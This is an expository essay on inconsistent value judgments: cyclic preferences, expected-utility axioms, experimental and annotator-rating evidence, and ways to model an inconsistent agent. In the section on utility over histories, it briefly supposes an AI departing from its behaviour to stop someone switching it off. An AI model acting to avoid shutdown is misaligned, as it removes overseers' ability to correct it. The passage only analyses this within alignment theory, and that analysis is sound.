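# Inconsistent value judgments and the problem of saying what an agent wants

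## What does it mean for value judgments to be inconsistent?

A normative judgment is a judgment that something is good or right, that one thing is better than another, or that someone has reason to do something. People make such judgments about jobs, laws and friends as well as about large moral questions, and one person's judgments often conflict. For example, someone may believe that lying is always wrong and also that a particular lie was right. Judgments are inconsistent, roughly, when they cannot all be correct or when no one could follow them all.

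Philosophers have long treated inconsistent value judgments as a test of moral theories and of rationality. For economists and decision theorists, they are an obstacle. The standard way to describe a person's preferences in these fields is to assign higher numbers to better options, which works only if the preferences are consistent. Researchers in artificial intelligence face the same problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that the main methods for teaching machines what people want assume that a single numerical function models human preferences well. If a person's judgments contradict one another, there may be no such function.

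### Preferences, objectives and reasons

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, which a person shows in choice or states in words. Some economists equate preference with choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead take it to be a kind of judgment that explains choice. Only the second view allows someone who has to pick between any two options to do so without preferring either.

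An objective is what an agent is trying to bring about. It is commonly represented by a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Machine learning uses a similar representation, the reward function, which assigns numbers to situations and actions. Engineers train a system to maximise it, or assume that a person already does. Neither definition refers to pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that one can take utility as basic and use it to determine what to prefer, or take preferences as basic and derive the utilities from them. On the second view, the numbers only summarise the preferences and give no further reason for them.

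A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action or attitude. Suppose Lois doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The fact that it does is a reason for her not to eat it, however much she wants to. So what someone prefers can differ from what she has reason to do.

### A funder and three grants

Suppose someone who funds charities repeatedly compares three possible grants, A, B and C, two at a time. She chooses A over B in 80% of cases, B over C in 70%, and C over A in 60%.

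Her majority answers form a cycle: A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function can match them, whatever numbers it assigns. The first two answers require A to have a higher number than B, and B a higher number than C. A's number must then be higher than C's, but her third answer requires C's to be higher than A's. For any finite set of options, a utility function can reproduce a person's preferences if and only if the person can rank every pair (counting a tie as a ranking) and, whenever X is ranked at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, X is also ranked at least as high as Z.

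The cycle also causes a practical problem. When she chooses between two grants, she can pick the one she usually prefers. But if she is choosing among all three and can fund only one, then whichever she picks, there is another she usually prefers.

### Kinds of inconsistency

Sensible-looking comparisons can produce a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. A buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier and the rest are equally good, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. Each preference has a reasonable basis, but the three can't be combined into a ranking. Some philosophers reply that a finer description of the options would remove the cycle. The funder may be in the same position as the buyer if a different merit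 stands out in each pair of grants.

Other inconsistencies involve only one option. Suppose the funder approves a surgical programme when its report gives a survival rate of 90%, but rejects it when the report gives a death rate of 10%. She has reached opposite verdicts on the same programme, though the reports differ only in wording. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

A general principle can also contradict a judgment about a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. Unlike the ornament buyer, Ravi is not ranking anything, so a method that looks only at pairwise choices would miss the inconsistency.

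Plans can also reverse as time passes. In January, the funder judges it better to give a charity $110,000 in December than $100,000 in November. In November, having learned nothing new, she gives the $100,000 instead. If she could have predicted this in January, she has two standing views about the same pair of payments, and which one she acts on depends on the date.

Finally, someone may have a preference that she herself rejects. The funder notices that she favours charities whose directors flatter her, thinks she ought not to, and goes on doing it. The nearest case in the philosophical literature is akrasia, or weakness of will, in which a person believes she ought to do something but does not intend to. The funder might consistently put flattery ahead of results, and an observer who saw only her choices would then find no inconsistency in them.

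### What can pass for inconsistency

Incompleteness is the absence of any ranking between two options, even a tie. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. She has not contradicted herself, because she has no judgment on the matter. She is not indifferent either, since a small bonus on one side would break a tie but would not settle this comparison for her. Some gaps close on reflection, some could close in several ways, and some may never close because the merits share no common scale. Most decision theorists ask only that a person *could* fill the gaps without breaking any other rule. A cycle of judgments fails this test because adding more judgments cannot remove it, so the person has to give up one she already holds.

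An agent can also be uncertain without being inconsistent. A mountaineer who does not know what the weather will do can have coherent preferences about whether to go for the summit, given her estimate of the odds. Similarly, an agent can be unsure what it values without its values contradicting each other. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) treats an agent's utility function as a provisional hypothesis, and argues that agents who refine theirs before acting do better than agents who maximise the one they start with.

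Random error cannot explain the funder's percentages if she has a true ranking and gets each comparison right more often than wrong. Her majority answers would then follow that ranking, but they form a cycle, with A over B, B over C, and C over A. The most common model of such error in machine learning is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The funder chooses A over B 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, and B over C 70% of the time, which is odds of 7 to 3. Under the model these odds multiply, so she should choose A over C with odds of 28 to 3, or about 90% of the time, but she does so 40% of the time.

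Perhaps, then, she keeps changing her mind, with a consistent ranking each time. This is a better hypothesis, and a majority cycle alone does not refute it. Suppose she ranks the grants A > B > C a third of the time, B > C > A another third, and C > A > B the rest. She would choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Her majority choices then form a cycle, although she is consistent at every moment.

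Switching between consistent rankings cannot produce the funder's percentages, however. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three percentages cannot add up to more than 200, however she mixes her rankings. Hers add up to 210. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* gives the same condition as an inequality, P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1, and here the left-hand side is 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.1. Combining switching with slips cannot explain the percentages either. Slips pull a percentage towards 50, so the underlying rankings would have to produce percentages even further above 50, with an even larger total.

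The running example assumes that two conditions hold. First, the funder's percentages must be her long-run rates, because an excess of ten points means little in a small sample. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used 15 choices for each pair of items, and chance alone could easily produce the funder's excess at that number. With a thousand choices per pair, the excess would be hard to explain by chance. Second, she must have answered the three kinds of question over the same period. If she compared A with B in spring and C with A in autumn, an ordinary change of mind in between would explain the excess. These assumptions make the funder a harder case than most real people whose answers vary.

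### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Grants rarely have certain results, so a full account of the funder's objectives must cover gambles as well as sure things. The standard theory comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 set out conditions on preferences among lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. The usual modern statement has four axioms:

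- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or ranks them level.
- Transitivity: if she finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, she finds X at least as good as Z.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in her ranking, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.
- Independence: if she finds Y at least as good as X, then putting Y in place of X as one prize in a lottery, and leaving the rest alone, never makes the lottery worse.

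The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that she always ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales. Preferences over lotteries can therefore measure strength of preference. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

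The funder's majority preferences violate Transitivity, so by the theorem no utility function can represent them. People can also violate the axioms without having cyclic preferences. In a case that goes back to the economist Maurice Allais, a hundred tickets go into a draw. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But when they choose between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing, the same people choose the second gamble. If we set the utility of nothing at zero, their first choice requires 0.34·u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33·u($2,500), and their second requires it to be smaller. These choices violate Independence, and many of the people who make them see nothing wrong with them on reflection.

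The theorem connects the axioms with a representation, but it doesn't establish whether a sensible person obeys the axioms. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends Completeness, Transitivity and Independence by arguing that people who violate them can end up paying for a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rational agents need to obey the axioms.

### Structural and substantive rationality

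A person is structurally rational when her attitudes fit together, whatever their content, and substantively rational when she responds correctly to reasons. Someone who bets his life savings on a horse race is substantively irrational, even though his attitudes may fit together perfectly. Ravi's failure is structural because his beliefs about taxes conflict. A left-liberal will think he is right about income tax and wrong about taxes in general, and an anarcho-capitalist will think the opposite, but they can agree that he should not hold both beliefs.

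Cyclic preferences are a standard example of structural irrationality. We can tell that something is wrong with the funder's three majority preferences without knowing what A, B and C are, but we would have to know about the charities to tell *which* preference is the mistake. This holds generally on one leading view of structural requirements, the "wide-scope" view, which says that they forbid combinations of attitudes but leave open which attitude to give up. The Stanford entry on structural rationality gives the example of Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life but does not intend to. She could restore coherence either by forming the intention or by dropping the belief. Dropping the belief is clearly better, but coherence alone does not favour either option, so a procedure that aims only at coherence could make someone's values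 worse.

Philosophers disagree about how deep the distinction goes. Some hold that attitudes are structurally irrational because reasons could never support all of them at once. On this view, anyone with incoherent attitudes must have misjudged her reasons somewhere. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip (2021) argue against identifying structural rationality with responsiveness to reasons of any kind. In a common counterexample, a person's reasons permit but do not require a trip to the supermarket. She intends to go and knows that she must get on her bike to do so, but she does not intend to get on it. Her attitudes are incoherent, although her reasons permit each one on its own. If the counterexample is sound, the funder's cycle shows that the funder's preferences do not fit together, but it may not show that any one of them is mistaken.

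### Fit, explanation and a claim to guide action

We can ask whether a proposed account of what the funder wants fits her choices, whether it explains them, and whether a trustee or machine spending her money would have reason to follow it.

A description can easily fit her choices without explaining them. A table with the entries 80%, 70% and 60%, for example, fits her record exactly. An explanation would have to identify what produces those figures, for instance that she attends to whichever merit differs most between the two grants. Even a true explanation may not justify acting on her choices. If she usually chooses C over A because C's brochure has better photographs, that gives a trustee no reason to fund C.

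An account of what someone wants can also fit their answers poorly and still be a reasonable guide to acting for them. Suppose the funder spends a week studying the financial records of all three charities and then ranks them A, B, C. This ranking contradicts 60% of her earlier answers comparing A and C. A trustee might still reasonably follow it, because the funder had the most information when she made it.

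Economic theory has tended to treat these questions as one, since a person whose preferences obeyed the axioms, and who endorsed them, could have one utility function for all three purposes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three theses: that maximising utility describes how people behave, that it is the standard of rational agency, and that an AI system should act to satisfy a person's preferences. One can accept any of the three and reject the others.

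Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition (2004), an early proposal in AI alignment, a superintelligent machine would set aside people's current wishes as probably confused and inconsistent. It would act instead on what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and had longer to deliberate. The proposal relies on this idealised deliberation to justify the machine's actions, so a poor match with people's present choices is no objection to it. But the deliberation must also converge, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that what is good for people can always be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint.

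## How inconsistent are people's value judgments?

Many experiments find that a person's answers conflict, but few can distinguish between the possible sources of the conflict. One source is noise, such as slips and inattention. If noise is the only source, asking the same question often enough should reveal a single underlying ranking. Another is systematic bias, where answers shift in a predictable direction with something that should not matter, such as wording or order. Asking more often does not remove this bias. The third is a stable conflict, which remains after the person has noticed it and thought about it.

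### Cycles in choices between gambles

The best-known evidence of cyclic preferences is in Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky used five gambles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and each later one added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, so the last offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the chances as shaded sectors of a wheel, which made a difference of 1/24 hard to notice. They tended to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, and the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last. Eight people faced every pair 20 times, and for most of them, the gambles they chose more often in each pair formed a cycle. Tversky had picked these eight from 18 volunteers because their earlier answers leaned towards this pattern, so we can't infer how common such cycles are. But the pattern looks more like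 bias than noise, because ignoring small differences in chance would predictably produce it.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober objected in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a majority cycle is weak evidence of cyclic preferences because, as the funder's case showed, a person who switches between consistent rankings can produce one. They therefore tested a stricter condition, the limit of 200 on the sum of the three percentages, which the funder exceeded. They gave 18 people gambles modelled on Tversky's, again offering each pair 20 times, and found that switching between consistent rankings could account for nearly all the choices.

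But someone can pass this test without being consistent at every moment. Suppose a person has cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) a quarter of the time and picks a ranking at random the rest of the time. She will make each of these three choices 62.5% of the time. The three percentages add up to 187.5, which is under the limit of 200, so she passes.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani tried to get around this problem in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2022) by using response times as well as choices. People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, so response times provide information about preferences that choice frequencies don't. Among the cycles whose underlying preferences the method could identify, 19% in one dataset and 14% in another reflected cyclic preferences, so if the method is sound, noise can't explain every cycle.

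A cycle in answers pooled from many people is much weaker evidence that individuals are inconsistent. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the three rankings one person might switch between can also belong to three groups of people. If each group makes up less than half of the population, the majority preferences form a cycle even though nobody is inconsistent.

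### Budget choices

Economists also look for inconsistency in how people divide a budget. If someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, economists infer she likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle cost less, they infer she strictly prefers the one she bought. The revealed-preference test checks whether these inferences, chained together, ever contradict one another.

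For example, suppose the funder has $12,000 a year to spend on mosquito nets and vaccines. In the first year a net costs $1 and a vaccine $2, and she buys 2,000 nets and 5,000 vaccines. In the second year the prices are swapped, and she buys 5,000 nets and 2,000 vaccines. In each year, the bundle she bought in the other year would have cost only $9,000. So each purchase implies that she prefers the bundle she bought that year to the other one.

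The economist Sydney Afriat proposed an index of how serious such violations are. It is the largest fraction by which we can multiply every budget and infer preferences without contradiction. A perfectly consistent buyer scores 1, and the funder scores 0.75. If we treat her budget as $9,000, the other year's bundle would leave no money over, so we can't infer a strict preference from either purchase.

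Choi, Kariv and colleagues applied the index to 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). Each person made 25 decisions, dividing a budget between two accounts that were equally likely to pay out. The average score was about 0.88, so the typical person's choices were close to consistent, but few people would pass the test exactly. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth.

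The index measures the size of a violation, not its cause, so a low score could come from careless clicking or conflicting aims. A high score doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Someone who put everything into the first account every time would score 1, even when the second account offered more money at the same odds. The scores also may not measure a lasting trait. Nitsch et al. (2022) found that measures of individual rationality had low reliability in eight datasets with over 1,600 participants in total, so it is risky to label one person consistent and another inconsistent from a single session.

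### Moral judgments

In moral judgment, the strongest evidence is of bias. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes an experiment in which people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Of those told that 200 people would be saved under the safer programme, 72% chose it. Of those told that 400 people would die under it, which is the same outcome, 22% did. Each person read only one version, so nobody gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have answered differently had they read the other version.

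The order in which philosophers read moral scenarios affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), even though philosophers are familiar with such cases and have practice in spotting irrelevant differences. The study compared hundreds of philosophers with other academics and with non-academics. One pair of scenarios contrasted diverting a runaway vehicle so that it kills one person instead of five with pushing someone into its path to save the five. Participants were more likely to judge the two acts alike if they read about the pushing first. Order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so if a philosopher used her principles to check her judgments about cases, order could have influenced both.

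In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects of framing or order. The effects were also no smaller among people who reported already having a stable opinion or expertise on that issue. These results are evidence against inattention as the main explanation.

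These results do not show that the philosophers had a stable conflict, because nobody confronted them with the two answers and asked which to give up. The best case for stable conflict in moral judgment comes from argument rather than experiment. Philosophers have proved that some sets of widely held moral convictions cannot all be true.

### Ratings used to train AI

Developers train language models on ratings and comparisons by paid annotators, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for conflicts between ratings by the same annotator in two datasets. In PRISM, people score a chatbot's replies, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful a request is, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the items were similar and the scores differed by at least 15 points. On this measure,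 20% of the pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36% in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent.

These figures mix real conflicts with differences that may be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical replies, and only 44 of those pairs had replies from the same model. A robustness check with a much larger pool of PRISM pairs gives an inconsistency rate of 55%. That rate is nearly the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones, so much of the inconsistency may come from differences between the replies. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of requests differed in ways that should affect the score. The other three asked for the same thing in different words, yet 29% of their paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls a harm score of 100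 in one wording and 0 in another.

The 44 cleanest PRISM cases suggest some sources of this inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of them as "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no opinion on the matter. One annotator, for example, scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated little with their earlier answers. Another 14 cases were "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The non-attitudes are close to pure noise, whereas the constructed preferences may reflect considerations the annotator cares about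 but has not weighed against each other. However, the researchers classified the cases from their own reading of the content, without asking the annotators.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistent annotators tend to give higher or lower harm scores. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variance of the annotator's scores within the theme by the variance expected from the same number of her scores drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means that her scores within a theme are no more alike than her scores in general. Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. Annotators who were inconsistent by this measure were therefore also more permissive, and adding more annotators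 of the same mix would not cancel out this tendency. Age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the differences in the ratio, so inconsistent annotators cannot simply be screened out by such traits.

The permissive scores are not necessarily mistakes, because an annotator who judges each request by its seriousness, regardless of its theme, could have a ratio near 1 without contradicting herself.

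Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out high-inconsistency annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five annotators and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half of annotators flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts in PluriHarms (about 11%), and panels from the less consistent half flipped 11. Only the two counts together (28) come close to 18.6%, so the effect of removing the less consistent half may be nearer to 11%. Some of those flips may simply come from using fewer annotators on close calls. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether such filtering improves the reward models trained on the data.

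### Do people correct inconsistencies once they see them?

If an inconsistency is a mistake by a person's own standards, she should want to correct it when someone points it out. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) with 110 people, mostly students, who were playing for real money. Participants first decided, for each of six rules, whether to have choices between lotteries made for them according to the rule or to choose for themselves. They then made 33 lottery choices. Finally, they saw every case in which they had violated a rule they had selected, and could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

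About 85% of participants selected each rule, while about 10% selected rules that prescribed the opposite, such as a rule requiring cyclic choices. But people who selected a rule were no less likely to violate it. They did so 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not selected it, a difference that could be due to chance. The table shows what people did about their violations. Some rows do not add up to 100% because a few violations ended in other ways.

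| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice when the same pair comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Keep your favourite when another option disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a part that both lotteries share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
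| Take the lottery with better chances throughout | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the first row, people who had answered the same question in two ways usually chose to make their answers agree, as we would expect if the inconsistency were noise. The results for Transitivity suggest that most people who chose in a cycle did not want to. People were much less likely to revise their choices to satisfy Independence, which expected utility theory also needs.

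People who revise towards a rule might also just be deferring to whatever rule is on the screen, and the opposite rules serve as a control for this. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time, giving each participant equal weight. People revised towards the standard rule significantly more often than towards its opposite for only two rules, Transitivity and keeping one's favourite when another option disappears. For some of the other rules, there was too little data to conclude much. For example, people violated the opposite of the rule in the first row only seven times. Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 451 people on the rule about keeping one's favourite, and confirmed the original finding, with smaller effects.

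The evidence of deference is better for Independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran an online version with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of violations, and to fit its opposite in 31% too. Those who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule, while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. So people who think carefully may not all side with Independence.

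Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about the rules in general. They left out the absurd opposite rules, which they suspected had made the standard ones look good. They also let their 237 participants revisit all their choices, not just those that violated a rule, and showed them what both lotteries would pay in each draw. In one problem, the first lottery pays €9 slightly more often than the second and is otherwise just as good. But there is a 20% chance that the first pays nothing when the second would pay €30, and someone who wants to avoid that regret has an understandable reason to choose the second.

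Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and changed her choices to follow it, and intentional if she rejected the rule and kept violating it. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. Intentional violations significantly outnumbered mistakes for Transitivity too, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. Part of the gap arises because Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had selected a rule at the start, which left out those who had rejected it all along. The 70% figure also excludes people who changed their choices to follow the rule without accepting it, some of whom may have been correcting a mistake.

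A participant who rejects a rule and knowingly violates it has consistent judgments about the rule and the lotteries, though her preferences may be hard to represent with a utility function over money. Better candidates for stable conflict are the participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment who saw that their choices violated a rule and kept both the rule and the choices, which happened in 37% of cases. Some of them were probably tired. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, and participants therefore had more violations to review, the share of violations left unresolved rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last. Fatigue is a less plausible explanation for the 33%, but some of those participants may not have understood the conflict, or may not have thought it worth the effort to resolve when the prizes were at most $30.

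## Can an inconsistent agent be described as maximising something?

Some people see that their choices conflict and keep them anyway. We can still easily describe such a person as maximising something. No utility function over the three grants matches the funder's majority choices (A over B, B over C, C over A), but we could assign utilities to something other than the grants.

### Utility functions over whole histories

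A history is a complete record of the situations an agent faced and what it did in each. Suppose the funder's history is that she chose A over B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday and C over A on Wednesday. If we give that exact history a utility of 1 and every other history a utility of 0, her choices maximised utility. The cycle doesn't prevent this, because the function assigns no utility to A, B or C themselves.

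The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this kind of function to criticise an argument about advanced AI. According to the argument, a capable enough machine will not make inconsistent choices, so it will maximise expected utility, and so it will pursue goals relentlessly. Shah replied that the conclusion about goals does not follow, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. The function gives the machine a point at each step for doing what it would in fact do, and none otherwise. (The points must also stop for good after the first departure. Otherwise the machine might gain by departing once, for example to stop someone switching it off, and collecting more points later.) By this standard, even a robot that only twitches maximises utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly says of past behaviour that an agent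 could always have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other.

A utility function over histories fits the funder's record perfectly but explains none of it, since we can only write the function down once we already know what the agent does. Many such functions agree about Monday to Wednesday and disagree about Thursday, so the record gives us no reason to expect one choice on Thursday rather than another. An ordinary utility function is more useful because it is much shorter than the behaviour it describes. With 100 grants there are 4,950 pairs, but one number per grant is enough to determine the choice in every pair, so someone who has seen a few hundred choices can often predict the rest.

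The function doesn't help a trustee either. It ranks C above A on Wednesday only because the funder chose C. If she had chosen A, we would have written a function that ranked A higher, so nothing she did could count as a mistake. For the same reason, attempts to infer people's aims from behaviour alone can't rule out degenerate pairs of planner and reward, such as a perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing whatever the person did.

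Letting utility depend only on the final state of the world would exclude these functions, but it would also exclude some ordinary concerns. Someone who cares about keeping her word may think a grant to A is worse if she had promised the money to C, even if the money does the same good. So utility should depend on some facts about how an outcome came about, but it is difficult to say which.

### Redescribing the options

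A more modest way to remove the funder's cycle is to describe her options more finely. We can say that she chose "C when A was available" over "A when C was available", rather than just C over A. Doing this for all three pairs gives six options, each of which appears in only one comparison, so there is no cycle. We can then give each chosen option a utility of 1 and each rejected option 0. This works for any set of pairwise choices, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

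The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent by looking at the choices alone. In one of his examples, a dinner guest takes an apple if there are two in the basket, but takes nothing if there is only one. Her choices look inconsistent until we learn that she thinks it rude to take the last apple. On Sen's view, her aim or the norm she follows justifies describing the option as "taking the last apple" rather than just "taking an apple", and a record of her choices contains neither the aim nor the norm.

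In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is a man called Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, which frightens him. But given a choice between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. If it is rational for Maurice to care about cowardice, then staying at home to avoid a mountain is a different outcome from staying at home to avoid sightseeing, and his preferences do not form a cycle.

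In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson uses a similar rule, under which two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He thinks Maurice can rationally care about being a coward, but not about the bare fact that mountaineering was the alternative. So we can ask how Maurice would compare mountaineering with staying at home without being a coward, perhaps because he has already proved his courage. If he still prefers mountaineering, and prefers home without cowardice to Rome, then his preferences really are cyclic.

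Suppose the funder once promised C's director never to choose A over C. Giving to A would then break a promise if C was available, but not if only B was. It is rational to care about this difference, so Broome's rule permits the finer description. But if she picks C over A only because C's brochure looks better beside A's, the rule does not permit the finer description, and the cycle remains.

Both rules therefore require us to decide what it is rational for the funder to care about before we can tell whether her preferences are inconsistent, so the line between structural and substantive rationality is less sharp than it first seemed. We could see that something was wrong with her three preferences without knowing what A, B and C were, but only because we assumed that each letter stood for the same option every time.

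### One person as several agents

We could instead leave the options as they are and give the funder more than one ranking. Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler studied this approach in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002). In their model, a set of rankings accounts for someone's choices if every option she chooses is the best available in at least one of the rankings. Two rankings are enough for the funder's majority choices. The ranking A > B > C accounts for her choosing A over B and B over C, and C > B > A accounts for her choosing C over A.

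The same two rankings can even reproduce her percentages. She would have to follow A > B > C in 80% of comparisons between A and B, 70% of those between B and C, and 40% of those between A and C, and follow the reverse ranking the rest of the time. This is consistent with the earlier result that switching between consistent rankings cannot explain her percentages, because that result assumed she was equally likely to use a given ranking whichever pair she faced. If that likelihood can change from pair to pair, a ranking and its reverse can reproduce any percentages.

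The number of rankings therefore matters, as does what determines which one applies. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler asked how few rankings could account for a person's choices. They showed that with *n* options, *n* − 1 rankings are always enough, and that when *n* is large, almost all possible patterns of choice need that many. We would learn something about a person if two rankings were enough to account for her choices among 50 grants. But two rankings are always enough for three grants, so we learn nothing from finding that two fit the funder's choices.

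To explain her choices, we would need a rule for when each ranking applies. Suppose she ranks the grants A > B > C by cost per life saved, and C > B > A by how much she trusts the directors. She goes by cost unless the directors are very different, which is true only of A and C. This rule would produce her majority choices, much as ignoring small differences in chance would produce the cycles in Tversky's experiment. It also predicts how she would choose between new grants, so it could turn out to be wrong.

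If we think of each ranking as belonging to a sub-agent, we can ask how the sub-agents decide together. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed in *Why Subagents?* that they act like a committee that requires unanimity. His follow-up, *Why Not Subagents?*, explains that he had been trying to work out the utility function of the world's financial markets. He concluded that a market of utility-maximising traders cannot be exploited but has no utility function of its own, because its preferences are incomplete. He then argued that we can view any system with incomplete preferences that cannot be exploited as a market or committee of this kind, and suggested that people may be roughly like this.

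Under unanimity, the committee prefers one option to another only if the change would make at least one member better off and no member worse off. When members disagree, the committee has no preference, and Wentworth assumes that it keeps what it has. This rule cannot produce a cycle. Suppose the committee preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Moving from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A would then raise at least one member's utility at each step and never lower anyone's. Some member would therefore end with more utility than they started with, which is impossible because the committee is back at A.

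Majority rule can produce a cycle, as it did for the three groups of people with different rankings. So if the funder's majority choices express her preferences, a committee that decides by majority can represent her, but Wentworth's committee cannot.

A defender of unanimity could reply that the choices don't express her preferences. Perhaps her sub-agents disagree about every pair, so she keeps the default grant. If the default is usually A when she compares A with B, B when she compares B with C, and C when she compares C with A, she will choose in a circle without preferring any grant to another. We could test this by changing the defaults, which should reverse her choices if the reply is right. The reply is less plausible for Tversky's participants, who chose between two gambles without already holding either.

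A unanimous committee also may not keep its incomplete preferences for long. Suppose two sub-agents expect one of two equally likely offers. One offer would raise the first sub-agent's utility by 3 and lower the second's by 1, and the other would do the opposite. Without an agreement, one of the sub-agents will veto whichever offer arrives. If they agree in advance to accept either offer, each expects to gain 1 (half of 3, minus half of 1), so both favour the agreement. Once they have made it, the committee treats these offers as if it were maximising the sum of their utilities.

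### Paying to go in a circle

Wentworth sets cyclic preferences aside because an agent with them can be led to waste money. The standard demonstration is the money pump. Suppose the funder is about to give to A, and a broker offers to move the money to C for a $100 fee. She prefers C to A, so she pays. The broker then offers to move the money from C to B, and then from B to A, for another $100 each time. She prefers the new grant each time, so she pays again and ends up giving to A, as she had planned, but $300 poorer.

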